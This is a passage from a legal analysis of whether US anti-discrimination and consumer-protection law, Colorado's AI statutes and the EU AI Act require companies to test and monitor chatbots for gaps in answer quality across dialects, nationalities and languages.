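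Language is more closely connected to national origin, but American courts do not treat them as the same. In *Sandoval*, Alabama offered its driving test only in English. Martha Sandoval, who spoke Spanish, challenged the policy's effect on people from other countries and lost because private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulation against discriminatory effects.

An organisation can use language as a pretext for discriminating by national origin. If a company set its chatbot to give unhelpful answers in Spanish because it wanted fewer Mexican customers, that would be intentional discrimination. But if a chatbot gives worse answers in Tamil because its developer found little Tamil text, a claim would normally need a law that covers unintended discriminatory effects.

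Health care is an exception. The Section 1557 regulation has a separate section on meaningful access for people with limited English proficiency, which requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations where accuracy is essential. The section protects patients without making them prove that language is a proxy for national origin, but it does not require a hospital to measure how often its chatbot is wrong in each language.

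### When a user's nationality lowers answer quality

A chatbot could answer a tax question correctly until the user mentions being Iranian, and then get it wrong, without anyone at the company intending this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Opus, where among highly educated users the model did worse for those who were Iranian.

"Iranian" can refer to citizenship or ancestry. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that discrimination based on citizenship is not in itself national-origin discrimination under Title VII. A claimant would therefore have a stronger case by showing that the model's answers depend on where users come from, for example by testing it with prompts from users who describe themselves as American citizens born in Iran.

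A plaintiff could argue disparate treatment on the ground that the trait itself changed the answer. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court found intentional sex discrimination despite the benevolent motive, because the policy openly treated women differently. On this argument, a model that gives worse answers when a prompt contains the word "Iranian" also treats people differently because of a stated trait, whatever its developers intended.

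But managers at Johnson Controls wrote a policy that they knew separated women from men, while nobody at the chatbot company wrote a rule about Iranians. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state's preference for hiring veterans, nearly all of whom were men, although legislators could foresee the effect on women. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A company that did not know about the gap in answer quality would not meet that definition.

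A claim based only on the model's behavior would therefore probably fail under Section 1981 and Title VI, though no appeals court appears to have decided the point for a chatbot. Evidence of relevant choices by people at the company would make the claim stronger. A company that stores users' nationality in memory and supplies it to the model has chosen to use that trait, even if it did not choose to give worse answers. If the company then learned that some groups were getting worse answers and fixed the same fault only for other groups, a court could more easily infer intent.

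Under *Feeney*, knowing about a disparity does not by itself prove intentional discrimination, but it can be evidence of it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities when it investigates intentional discrimination under Title VI, and the Justice Department also accepts this use. A test report showing a gap could therefore help a claimant even where disparate-impact claims are no longer available. The report would be much weaker evidence against a company that promptly fixed the gap than against one that left it in place.

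### State law: New Jersey and California

New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination covers unintended discriminatory effects in public accommodations as well as in employment and housing. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025 and set out how disparate impact claims work. The state called them the most comprehensive state rules of their kind but said they create no additional liability, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025). The Division's *Disparate Impact Discrimination Rule Notice of Proposal* (2024) traces the theory to court decisions in employment and housing, so the theory has a firmer basis in those areas than in public accommodations.

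A chatbot may not count as a "place of public accommodation". New Jersey courts have read "place" broadly, applying the state's anti-discrimination statute to Little League baseball and the Boy Scouts, neither of which operates from a single site. The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled for the Scouts on First Amendment grounds. A shop's chatbot would be easier to bring under the statute than a general one, because the shop is already covered.

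If the statute covers Amazon's Rufus, a Black customer who challenged the chatbot would need empirical evidence that it has a disproportionately negative effect on Black customers, not just one failed question about a jacket. The audit by Harvey and colleagues shows how Rufus handled certain sentences. The rules also accept surveys and population statistics, which could help show who writes such sentences. Amazon would then have to prove that its practice was necessary to a core interest of the company and effectively served that interest. The customer could still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test is stricter in housing, where a landlord who uses a chatbot must prove that no such alternative exists.

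A claimant can sometimes bring a claim before any harm occurs. The rules cover a practice that an organisation has approved or announced if evidence shows it will have a disparate impact, but not ideas still under internal discussion. Test results that show a gap in answer quality could therefore support a claim before a chatbot launches.

The rules also address part of Abiri and Towfigh's objection that a generative model offers no specific practice to challenge, because they expressly include practices that rely on an outside vendor's "systems". If such a practice has a disparate impact, the deployer must take reasonable steps to ensure that the vendor's system complies with the law. Under state guidance described in Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes the Lead on AI Accountability in the Workplace*, employers also can't escape liability on the grounds that a third party developed a tool or that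 they don't understand how it works.

This is not a general duty to monitor. The rules do not define "reasonable steps", but a deployer that never asked its vendor for test results would have little evidence that it took them. The rules are more specific about hiring. Under them, an automated hiring tool may have a disparate impact if the employer has not shown through adequate testing that it does not harm protected groups. The rules have no similar passage about chatbots that serve customers.

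New Jersey protects nationality as well as national origin and ancestry, so the distinction between citizenship and origin matters less there. The state's rules do not list schooling or English proficiency as protected traits, but under them a requirement to speak good English at work can have a disparate impact based on national origin or ancestry. The same is true when schools and colleges limit the use of "any particular language or dialect". That passage covers restrictions on students and parents, so it does not clearly apply to a college chatbot that merely handles a dialect badly.

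A few other state laws also cover discriminatory effects, mainly in the public sector. Illinois lets people sue state and local government bodies over racially discriminatory effects, and California's rules for state-funded programs also cover discriminatory effects. The federal government has begun to oppose some state laws of this kind. In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)* (2026).

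The Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's main law against discrimination by private businesses, protects more of the relevant traits than New Jersey's statute but generally requires intent. It explicitly protects citizenship, immigration status and primary language. If a company deliberately gave Spanish speakers worse answers, they would not need to show that language was a proxy for national origin. The Act covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy lawyer could sue the payment company Square over terms on its website that excluded his profession.

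The same court ruled in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991) that disparate impact is not enough to violate the Act, so a chatbot that unintentionally answers Spanish speakers worse probably does not violate it. The Act also does not require businesses to offer services in languages other than English unless another law does. Disability claims are the exception to the intent requirement, because any violation of the ADA also violates the Unruh Act, with minimum damages of $4,000.

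## Whether American consumer protection law applies

Consumer protection law covers an ordinary chatbot more clearly than civil rights law does. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in most kinds of business, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to a retailer's chatbot. It protects every consumer, and a company can violate it without meaning to. A gap in answer quality that affects people with little schooling therefore matters as much under Section 5 as one that affects a racial group. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so users can't sue under it. For a first violation, the FTC usually gets an order requiring the company to change its conduct rather than a fine.

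### When an accuracy claim is deceptive

Suppose a company advertises its assistant as "95% accurate". That is true on average, but the company's own tests show that the assistant gets only 80% of questions right when users write in African American English.

The FTC would ask whether the claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect a choice such as which assistant to pay for. A claim about how well a product works is nearly always material. Someone who writes in the dialect could reasonably take the 95% figure to describe the answers she will get, though the company would reply that everyone understands it is an average. That reply is weaker if the company aimed the advertisement at Black customers, because the FTC judges a targeted advertisement from the target group's point of view. A company that had said only "accurate" could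 argue that the word is too vague to mislead anyone.

Two settled FTC cases resemble this one. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its model was trained on academic writing. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this claim. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, cite both cases as proper uses of Section 5 because each concerned a claim about what a product could do.

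A business also needs a reasonable basis for its claims, as EPIC (2026), a privacy research center in Washington, points out. A company that promises equal accuracy for everyone must therefore have tests that support the promise before it advertises, and after the model is updated, the old tests may no longer support it. This requirement is the closest Section 5 comes to a duty to monitor answer quality, but a company can avoid it by not making the promise.

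Silence about a known gap in answer quality is harder to call deceptive than a false claim about it. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer knew that hot fuel could spray from its tractors and did not adequately warn farmers. The FTC decided that this silence was unfair but not deceptive.

### When a known gap is unfair

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The company in the example could be engaging in an unfair practice even if it had never advertised its accuracy.

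A small harm to many people can be substantial, according to a 1985 appeals court decision that EPIC quotes. A wrong answer about a benefits deadline can cost someone money. A shopper who has to ask twice about a jacket loses only a few seconds, which would make a weak case even if it happened to many shoppers. Condescension alone would probably not be enough, because the FTC does not usually count purely emotional harm.

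Users usually have no way to tell that a confident answer is wrong, so they can't avoid the injury it causes. When a chatbot refuses to answer, they know it and can rephrase the question or try another chatbot. The unfairness test therefore fits wrong answers better than the refusals and evasions that make up much of the measured gap in some models.

The company would then argue that its assistant benefits everyone, including users who write in the dialect. The FTC could answer that it is challenging the decision to leave a known fault in place, not the decision to offer an assistant. The company has little to justify leaving the fault in place if a cheap fix exists, but it has a serious defense if the fix would make answers worse for other users.

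### The Rite Aid order

The FTC has treated a failure to test and monitor an AI system as part of an unfair practice. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before or after deploying it, and that the resulting injuries fell especially on "Black, Asian, Latino, and women consumers". Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) adds that the company allegedly had no procedure for tracking how often its matches were wrong.

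Rite Aid settled with the FTC under an order that banned it from using facial recognition for five years and made it delete the photos it had collected and any models derived from them, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Before deploying any automated biometric surveillance system after that, Rite Aid had to set up a program to identify and address risks to consumers. Legal Dive reports that the company would have to test accuracy regularly, train employees and monitor for disproportionate effects by race or gender. It would also have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control. The FTC required the chief executive to certify compliance every year.

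These terms transfer to a chatbot fairly easily:

| What the order demands | A chatbot company's equivalent |
|---|---|
| A monitoring program before deployment | Tests for answer-quality gaps before release |
| Regular accuracy tests | Repeat tests on a schedule and after each model update |
| Checks for disproportionate effects by race or gender | Separate error rates for each group or dialect |
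| Training for employees who act on matches | Training for staff who review answers and complaints |
| An end to use if the company can't control the risks | Withdrawal of the chatbot from tasks where the gap persists |
| Yearly certification by the chief executive | A named executive who signs the test report |

The order is weaker as a precedent. It binds only Rite Aid, and no court ruled on the FTC's theory. False accusations of theft are also worse than most wrong answers from a language model, and shoppers did not choose to have their faces scanned. There is also no record of how well the monitoring works, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the five-year ban ended.

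### Whether discrimination itself can be unfair

EPIC argues that algorithmic discrimination usually meets all three parts of the unfairness test. It says people lose homes or jobs, they can't choose which technology a landlord or employer uses to screen them, and no benefit outweighs the loss. EPIC cites the FTC's 2022 case against Passport, a group of car dealerships, in which the FTC alleged that charging Black and Latino customers more than similar White customers was unfair.

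Opponents reply that Congress banned discrimination in separate statutes, each with its own protected traits, covered fields and defenses, and that applying a general ban on unfairness to discrimination would let an agency bypass those limits. A federal court in Texas accepted a similar argument in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice under a ban worded much like Section 5. The court held that the agency needed clear authorization from Congress for so large a power. Under Section 5, public policy, which would include civil rights policy, also may not be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

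The opponents have the stronger argument where the only injury is unequal treatment. But the FTC could challenge a gap in answer quality without relying on the theory they dispute. A user who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer has suffered an ordinary consumer injury, and the FTC could prove it without showing that the user belongs to a protected group. A comparison between groups would then be evidence that the company knew where its product failed.

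### What state attorneys general can do

Every state has a law against deceptive practices, and most also ban unfair ones. State attorneys general can investigate and sue companies under these laws, often for civil penalties, and in most states consumers can sue too. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, said that states can hold AI companies legally accountable for public statements about their models. It also cited its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest over discriminatory screening technology, which it reached under the state's consumer protection statute.

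A Texas case is closer to the example of the 95% accurate assistant. In 2024 the state's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarized patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. The settlement required Pieces to explain how it calculates any such figure. A state could apply the same reasoning to an overall accuracy figure and ask whose questions were included in the average.

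These powers do not depend on the FTC's priorities, but many state laws, including Massachusetts's, direct courts to take guidance from the FTC's reading of Section 5. A change in that reading can therefore affect state cases too.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out Colorado's AI law as one that might force models to give false results. The FTC responded in July 2026 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued by a 2–0 vote and open for comment until July 31.

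Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains the FTC's premise that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to give users accurate answers within the limits of the technology. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other aim may therefore be deceiving its customers. One of the FTC's examples is a developer who trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct supposed "historical injustices". A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, do not violate Section 5 by themselves if they result from technical limits, but misleading customers about how often they happen can.

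The FTC also claims preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state AI laws, but argues that the Act impliedly preempts any state law that requires a company to deceive consumers.

The ACLU (2026) replies that the government may not police the editorial choices developers make about what their models say. The ACLU treats hiring, lending and housing decisions differently, because discrimination there is conduct, not protected speech. It also denies that civil rights law reduces accuracy. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favored men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Removing the bias from such a system makes its recommendations more accurate.

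EPIC replies that reasonable people assume companies obey civil rights law, so a company that adjusts its model to comply does not mislead them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data about what users expect, although it demands evidence from companies for their claims. They also object that the FTC would turn a rule about truthful advertising into a rule about how to design a model.

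Companies could use the same free-speech argument against a state that made them publish the results of bias tests. The three groups think courts would probably accept a requirement to disclose plain facts, but they warn that today's benchmarks are too unreliable to support such a requirement.

The FTC's preemption claim is weak. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that a policy statement is not a rule and creates no new obligations. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point to the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce its internet policy principles against Comcast, which an appeals court rejected in 2010 because policy statements do not delegate authority. The International Center for Law & Economics also thinks implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. It suggests the FTC may only mean that obeying state law is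 no defense to a Section 5 case, which would be a much narrower claim.

The statement was still a proposal in the Federal Register at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

### Whether closing a gap would suppress accuracy

Monitoring does not change answers, so it cannot by itself violate the FTC's proposed policy. A conflict could arise only from what a company does with the results.

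If Amazon trained Rufus to understand the jacket question in dialect, the true answer would stay the same and more shoppers would receive it. The FTC says users expect this. The National Consumer Law Center also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate.

Altering a true answer is different. Suppose a user asks which of two neighborhoods has more reported burglaries, and the developer has trained the chatbot to call them equal to avoid reflecting badly on a minority group. The user gets a false answer without knowing why, and the FTC's theory would cover that.

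A fix that helps one group but slightly hurts another is harder to classify. Suppose it raises accuracy in African American English from 80% to 90% but lowers accuracy in standard English from 97% to 96%. If a tenth of all questions are in the dialect, overall accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points. If only a twentieth are, it falls by about 0.45 points, and the FTC could say that the company had put equality ahead of accuracy without telling anyone. Making answers worse for the well-served group only to narrow the gap would be even harder to defend.

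A company can protect itself by scoring answers from before and after a fix against the same answer key, and by keeping the results for each group as well as the total. This works best for factual questions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF observe that accuracy applies to a single fact but makes little sense for a language model's behavior as a whole. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* identifies prominent disclosure as a way to comply with both federal and state law when a fix does trade some accuracy for equality. Arnold & Porter say it is unclear whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

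The FTC's premise that companies implicitly promise accurate answers could even help users who get worse ones, because the promise would extend to every user, including those who write in a dialect. The main obstacle is the exception for technical limits, since a gap caused by scarce training data looks like such a limit. It looks less like one after the company has found a workable fix and decided not to use it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office similarly says that hallucinations may come to depend on developers' design choices as the technology improves.

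### Colorado's two AI statutes

In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in treatment or impact. The protected traits included limited proficiency in English.

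The act turned this duty of care into specific tasks. Most deployers had to run a risk-management program, describe in an impact assessment how they monitored the system after deployment, and check every year that it was not causing discrimination. A deployer that found discrimination had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days. No other state had come as close to imposing a general duty to monitor AI systems for unequal effects.

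The Colorado act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on May 14, 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The FTC's July proposal therefore used an already repealed law as its main example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC also objects to the replacement, because AI companies might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

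SB 26-189 applies from January 1, 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions in much the same fields. Developers must give deployers specified documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. When someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the act divides fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue.

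Colorado dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments, the yearly checks and the reports to the attorney general. Deployers can still face claims under older civil rights laws, but the new act does not require them to look for discrimination. A separate Colorado law on insurers' use of data and algorithms remains in force.

Neither statute would have helped someone who gets worse answers from an ordinary chatbot very much. The 2024 act exempted chatbots that answer questions under a policy banning discriminatory or harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. It would have covered a bank's chatbot that scored loan applicants, but not Rufus or everyday use of ChatGPT, apart from a duty to tell people they were dealing with an AI system. SB 26-189 also excludes systems not intended for consequential decisions.

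The repeal also removed the law that xAI was challenging in its lawsuit against Colorado, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits. xAI would have to challenge SB 26-189 to get a ruling with much practical effect.

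## What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor its performance after release and document how accurate it is for particular groups of people. These duties do not cover most everyday uses of a chatbot. The EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, whereas Colorado repealed similar duties before they took effect.

A company's duties under the Act depend on whether its system has a high-risk purpose and whether the company provides a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. High-risk systems are subject to rules on accuracy and monitoring. General-purpose models have separate rules on documentation and, for the most capable models, on large-scale risks. Both sets of rules can apply to the same company because the Act treats a chatbot and the model inside it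 separately. If neither applies, the company has few duties beyond telling people that they are talking to an AI system and supporting AI literacy among its staff.

### Classifying a chatbot, a benefits assistant and a tutor

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. More often, it is high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment and essential services. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

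The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. Consultation on the draft closed on July 23. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but no final version appears to have been published by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

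Whether a general chatbot is high-risk depends on how the company presents it. Under the European Commission's draft, a chatbot is high-risk if the company's materials describe it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. To avoid the high-risk classification, the company would have to state concrete limits in all its materials, for example that schools may not use the chatbot to mark exams.

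Companies advertise general chatbots for nearly every kind of work, so many of these chatbots would be high-risk under the Commission's reading. A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose by "the specific context and conditions of use", and that selling a general tool does not mean intending every use on the list. The Commission would presumably answer that a provider could otherwise escape the rules by keeping its description vague. That is a good reason for the Commission's reading, but a court may still find that it stretches the definition.

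Even if a chatbot is high-risk, its provider might need accuracy figures for only a small part of what it does. The European Commission says, in discussing credit scores, that the compliance assessment should cover only a system's high-risk purpose. By the same logic, the provider would have to check how accurately the chatbot marks essays or screens job applicants, but not how well it answers a private user's tax question.

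A chatbot with a narrower purpose, such as Amazon's Rufus, which only helps people shop, can fall outside the list. The draft also excludes a university chatbot that answers prospective students' questions about admission, because it gives general information and does not influence who gets in. If that chatbot gave applicants with weak English the wrong entry requirements, some might never apply, but the Act's accuracy rules would not cover the mistake.

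An assistant that assesses benefit claims is high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it. This remains true when the assistant only makes a recommendation and a human case handler decides. The draft also classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim.

A provider can exempt a listed system that does only narrow, preparatory or similarly limited work and does not profile people. The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system. Examples in the draft include a chatbot that tells the case handler a claimant's age and one that finds the relevant legal provisions without applying them to the case.

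The draft also exempts tools that translate claims from a foreign language, on the grounds that translation does not decide eligibility. This reasoning is hard to accept for languages that models translate badly. A claimant could lose a benefit because the tool mistranslated a sentence about her income, and the case handler might have no way to notice. The exemption would not apply if the translation tool were part of a larger system that also assessed the claim.

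A welfare office can also make a general chatbot high-risk by setting it up to assess claims. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose, so the office takes on the provider's duties. But someone at home who asks the same chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit is not using it on an authority's behalf.

An AI tutor is high-risk if the grades it gives or proposes count towards a pupil's final result. A tutor that only gives feedback is not high-risk, unless the teacher also uses its reports to decide grades. Apps that pupils choose to use on their own are also not high-risk, unless they lead to a recognised certificate. The draft's examples of systems that are not high-risk include a tool that corrects pupils' pronunciation and a learning companion for pupils with dyslexia or autism, both of which serve pupils whose speech or writing a model may well misinterpret.

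### What providers and deployers must do

Eight provisions bear on accuracy for different groups:

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Which people it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Provider | Suitable data, examined for bias | Those "in relation to whom" the system is meant for use |
| Article 13 | Provider | Instructions that state performance and limits | Groups "on which" the system is meant for use |
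| Article 15 | Provider | Appropriate and consistent accuracy | None |
| Annex IV | Provider | A technical file with accuracy figures | Groups "on which" the system is meant for use |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Monitoring based on the instructions | None in the monitoring duty |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some others | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Groups "likely to be affected" |
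| Article 72 | Provider | Post-market monitoring | None |
| Article 73 | Provider | Reports of serious incidents | None |

Under Article 10, the provider of an AI tutor that grades essays would need training and test data that represent the pupils the tutor will grade, including those who write in a second language. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent and reduce them. These duties concern the data more than the grades and apply mainly before release.

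Article 15 requires the provider to declare the tutor's accuracy in its instructions. One average figure could satisfy this, because the article does not mention groups. The article also requires accuracy to stay consistent throughout the system's lifecycle, but this covers a decline over time more clearly than it covers unequal grading. A school could still argue that the tutor's accuracy is not "appropriate" if the tutor often misgrades one group.

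Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", which gives the provider some discretion. But it also requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. If the provider knows that the tutor marks essays in a regional dialect less accurately, it has to tell the school, whether or not it considers group figures appropriate.

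Annex IV requires the technical file to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends the system to be used. This is the Act's clearest requirement to measure accuracy by group. The file must also include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and dated and signed test reports. The provider shows the file to regulators but does not have to publish it.

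After release, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and providers must use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include keeping the technical file up to date. The file must contain accuracy figures for groups, so the provider has to keep those figures current.

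The strongest argument that the Act requires monitoring by group depends on combining several provisions, and no court has ruled on it. It also leaves open what the provider must measure. Article 72 allows monitoring that is proportionate to the risks, so the provider of an AI tutor might rerun its original tests after each update and say that its figures are current. Those tests could miss a problem that appears only when real pupils use the tutor.

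The school has a narrower duty under Article 26. It must monitor the tutor following the provider's instructions, pass relevant information to the provider and generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It should compare grades between native and second-language speakers if the instructions tell it to, but it has no clear duty to compare groups if the instructions don't mention them. If the school has reason to think the tutor endangers pupils' fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tutor.

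A state school would also have to carry out an Article 27 assessment before first using the tutor. Private companies that provide public services, or that use AI to assess credit or to price life or health insurance, have the same duty for their own systems. The assessment must state which groups are likely to be affected, what specific risks they face and what the school will do if those risks occur. The school must update the assessment when the facts change, but it does not have to measure whether its predictions were right.

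The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, must produce a questionnaire to help with these assessments. The Commission has already given EU-funded AI researchers a method that offers some guidance (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averages across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't cancel out a high risk of discrimination.

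Under Article 73, a serious incident includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically hurt. A gap in answer quality is not an incident by itself, but if it amounts to unlawful discrimination, the provider must report it, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within two days for some infringements that affect people in several countries. Providers can often argue that a disparity is justified and therefore lawful, so this duty may produce few reports about unequal accuracy.

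Monitoring records can also reach the bodies that enforce equality law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets these bodies request documents from the authorities that supervise AI systems, and those authorities must get them from the company if necessary. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask for a test of the high-risk system. A provider whose file omits figures for each group may therefore face a test designed by someone else.

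### People who ask and people who are assessed

The words "on which" in Article 13 and Annex IV most naturally describe the people a system assesses. A case handler who asks a benefits assistant about a claim is using the system on the claimant. The provider therefore needs performance figures for different groups of claimants, but not of case handlers.

Suppose the assistant gives worse legal answers to handlers who write in a second language. If the office assigns claims at random, every group of claimants is affected equally, so comparing results between groups would not reveal the fault. Once the provider knew of the fault, it would still have to mention it in the instructions, because a handler's way of writing is a circumstance that affects accuracy. To find such a fault, the provider has to vary the wording of the question as well as the details of the claimant.

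The two roles overlap in a tutor, because a pupil who submits an essay both supplies the text and is graded on it. Lower accuracy for essays in dialect therefore falls within the group wording. The wording is harder to apply if the tutor explains fractions poorly to the same pupil, and explaining fractions is not a high-risk purpose anyway.

It is less clear whether a chatbot is used "on" someone who asks it a question for her own benefit. A court could hold that it is, since she bears the consequences of a wrong answer and the Act aims to protect fundamental rights. But Article 50, which requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, uses different wording for her position, referring to systems that "interact directly with natural persons". The amended article on AI literacy also distinguishes the staff who operate a system from the people "on whom" it is to be used, although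 this gives little guidance on customers, who are neither staff nor clearly being assessed.

The narrower reading is more likely to prevail. Under it, a provider could leave accuracy for different groups of questioners out of its technical file, even if its chatbot were high-risk. The provider would still have to state known circumstances that reduce accuracy, and Article 10's looser phrase "in relation to whom" might still require test data that represent the questioners. The Act is therefore poorly suited to answer-quality gaps like those found in Rufus, because shopping is not a high-risk purpose and a shopper is not being assessed.

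### When the duties start

Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the benefits assistant and the grading tutor. The duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard written to support a law, is presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised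 standard for comparing accuracy between groups.

Article 72 formally applies already, because the Regulation postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But it can have little effect yet, since the postponed parts include both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring has to check.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties start. Under the original Act, the template would have been binding, but the European Parliament and Council made it voluntary so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. A template with a row for each relevant group would make comparisons between groups much more common, but providers could still use another format.

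If a provider lawfully put a type of system on the market before the new start date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the unchanged system are treated the same way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A benefits assistant released in November 2027 could therefore operate for more than two years without group accuracy figures. The Regulation does not specify whether replacing the language model inside a system is a significant change in design. It probably is when the replacement changes how the system assesses people. Companies replace their models often, so few systems are likely to keep this exemption for long.

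### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company may need to know its users' ethnicity to find out whether a system works equally well for different ethnic groups. Data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, and generally forbids companies to process them without a specific legal ground. The new Article 4a provides a legal ground for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and companies can use it now, before the high-risk duties begin.

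Article 4a allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary and meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company restricts re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- The company does not give other parties the data or access to it.
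- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The condition on other data matters most for language models. A company can often find a dialect gap with a matched-prompt test, which needs no information about real users. In that case, it could not claim to strictly need users' ethnicity. It would have a stronger claim if it wanted to know how often real users from each group received wrong answers, which artificial prompts cannot show.

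Two other conditions make long-term monitoring harder. Because a company must delete the data, it may have to collect a new sample each time it repeats the comparison. The ban on access by other parties appears to keep the data from an independent auditor, who would have to work with results alone or argue that they act as part of the company's own operation.

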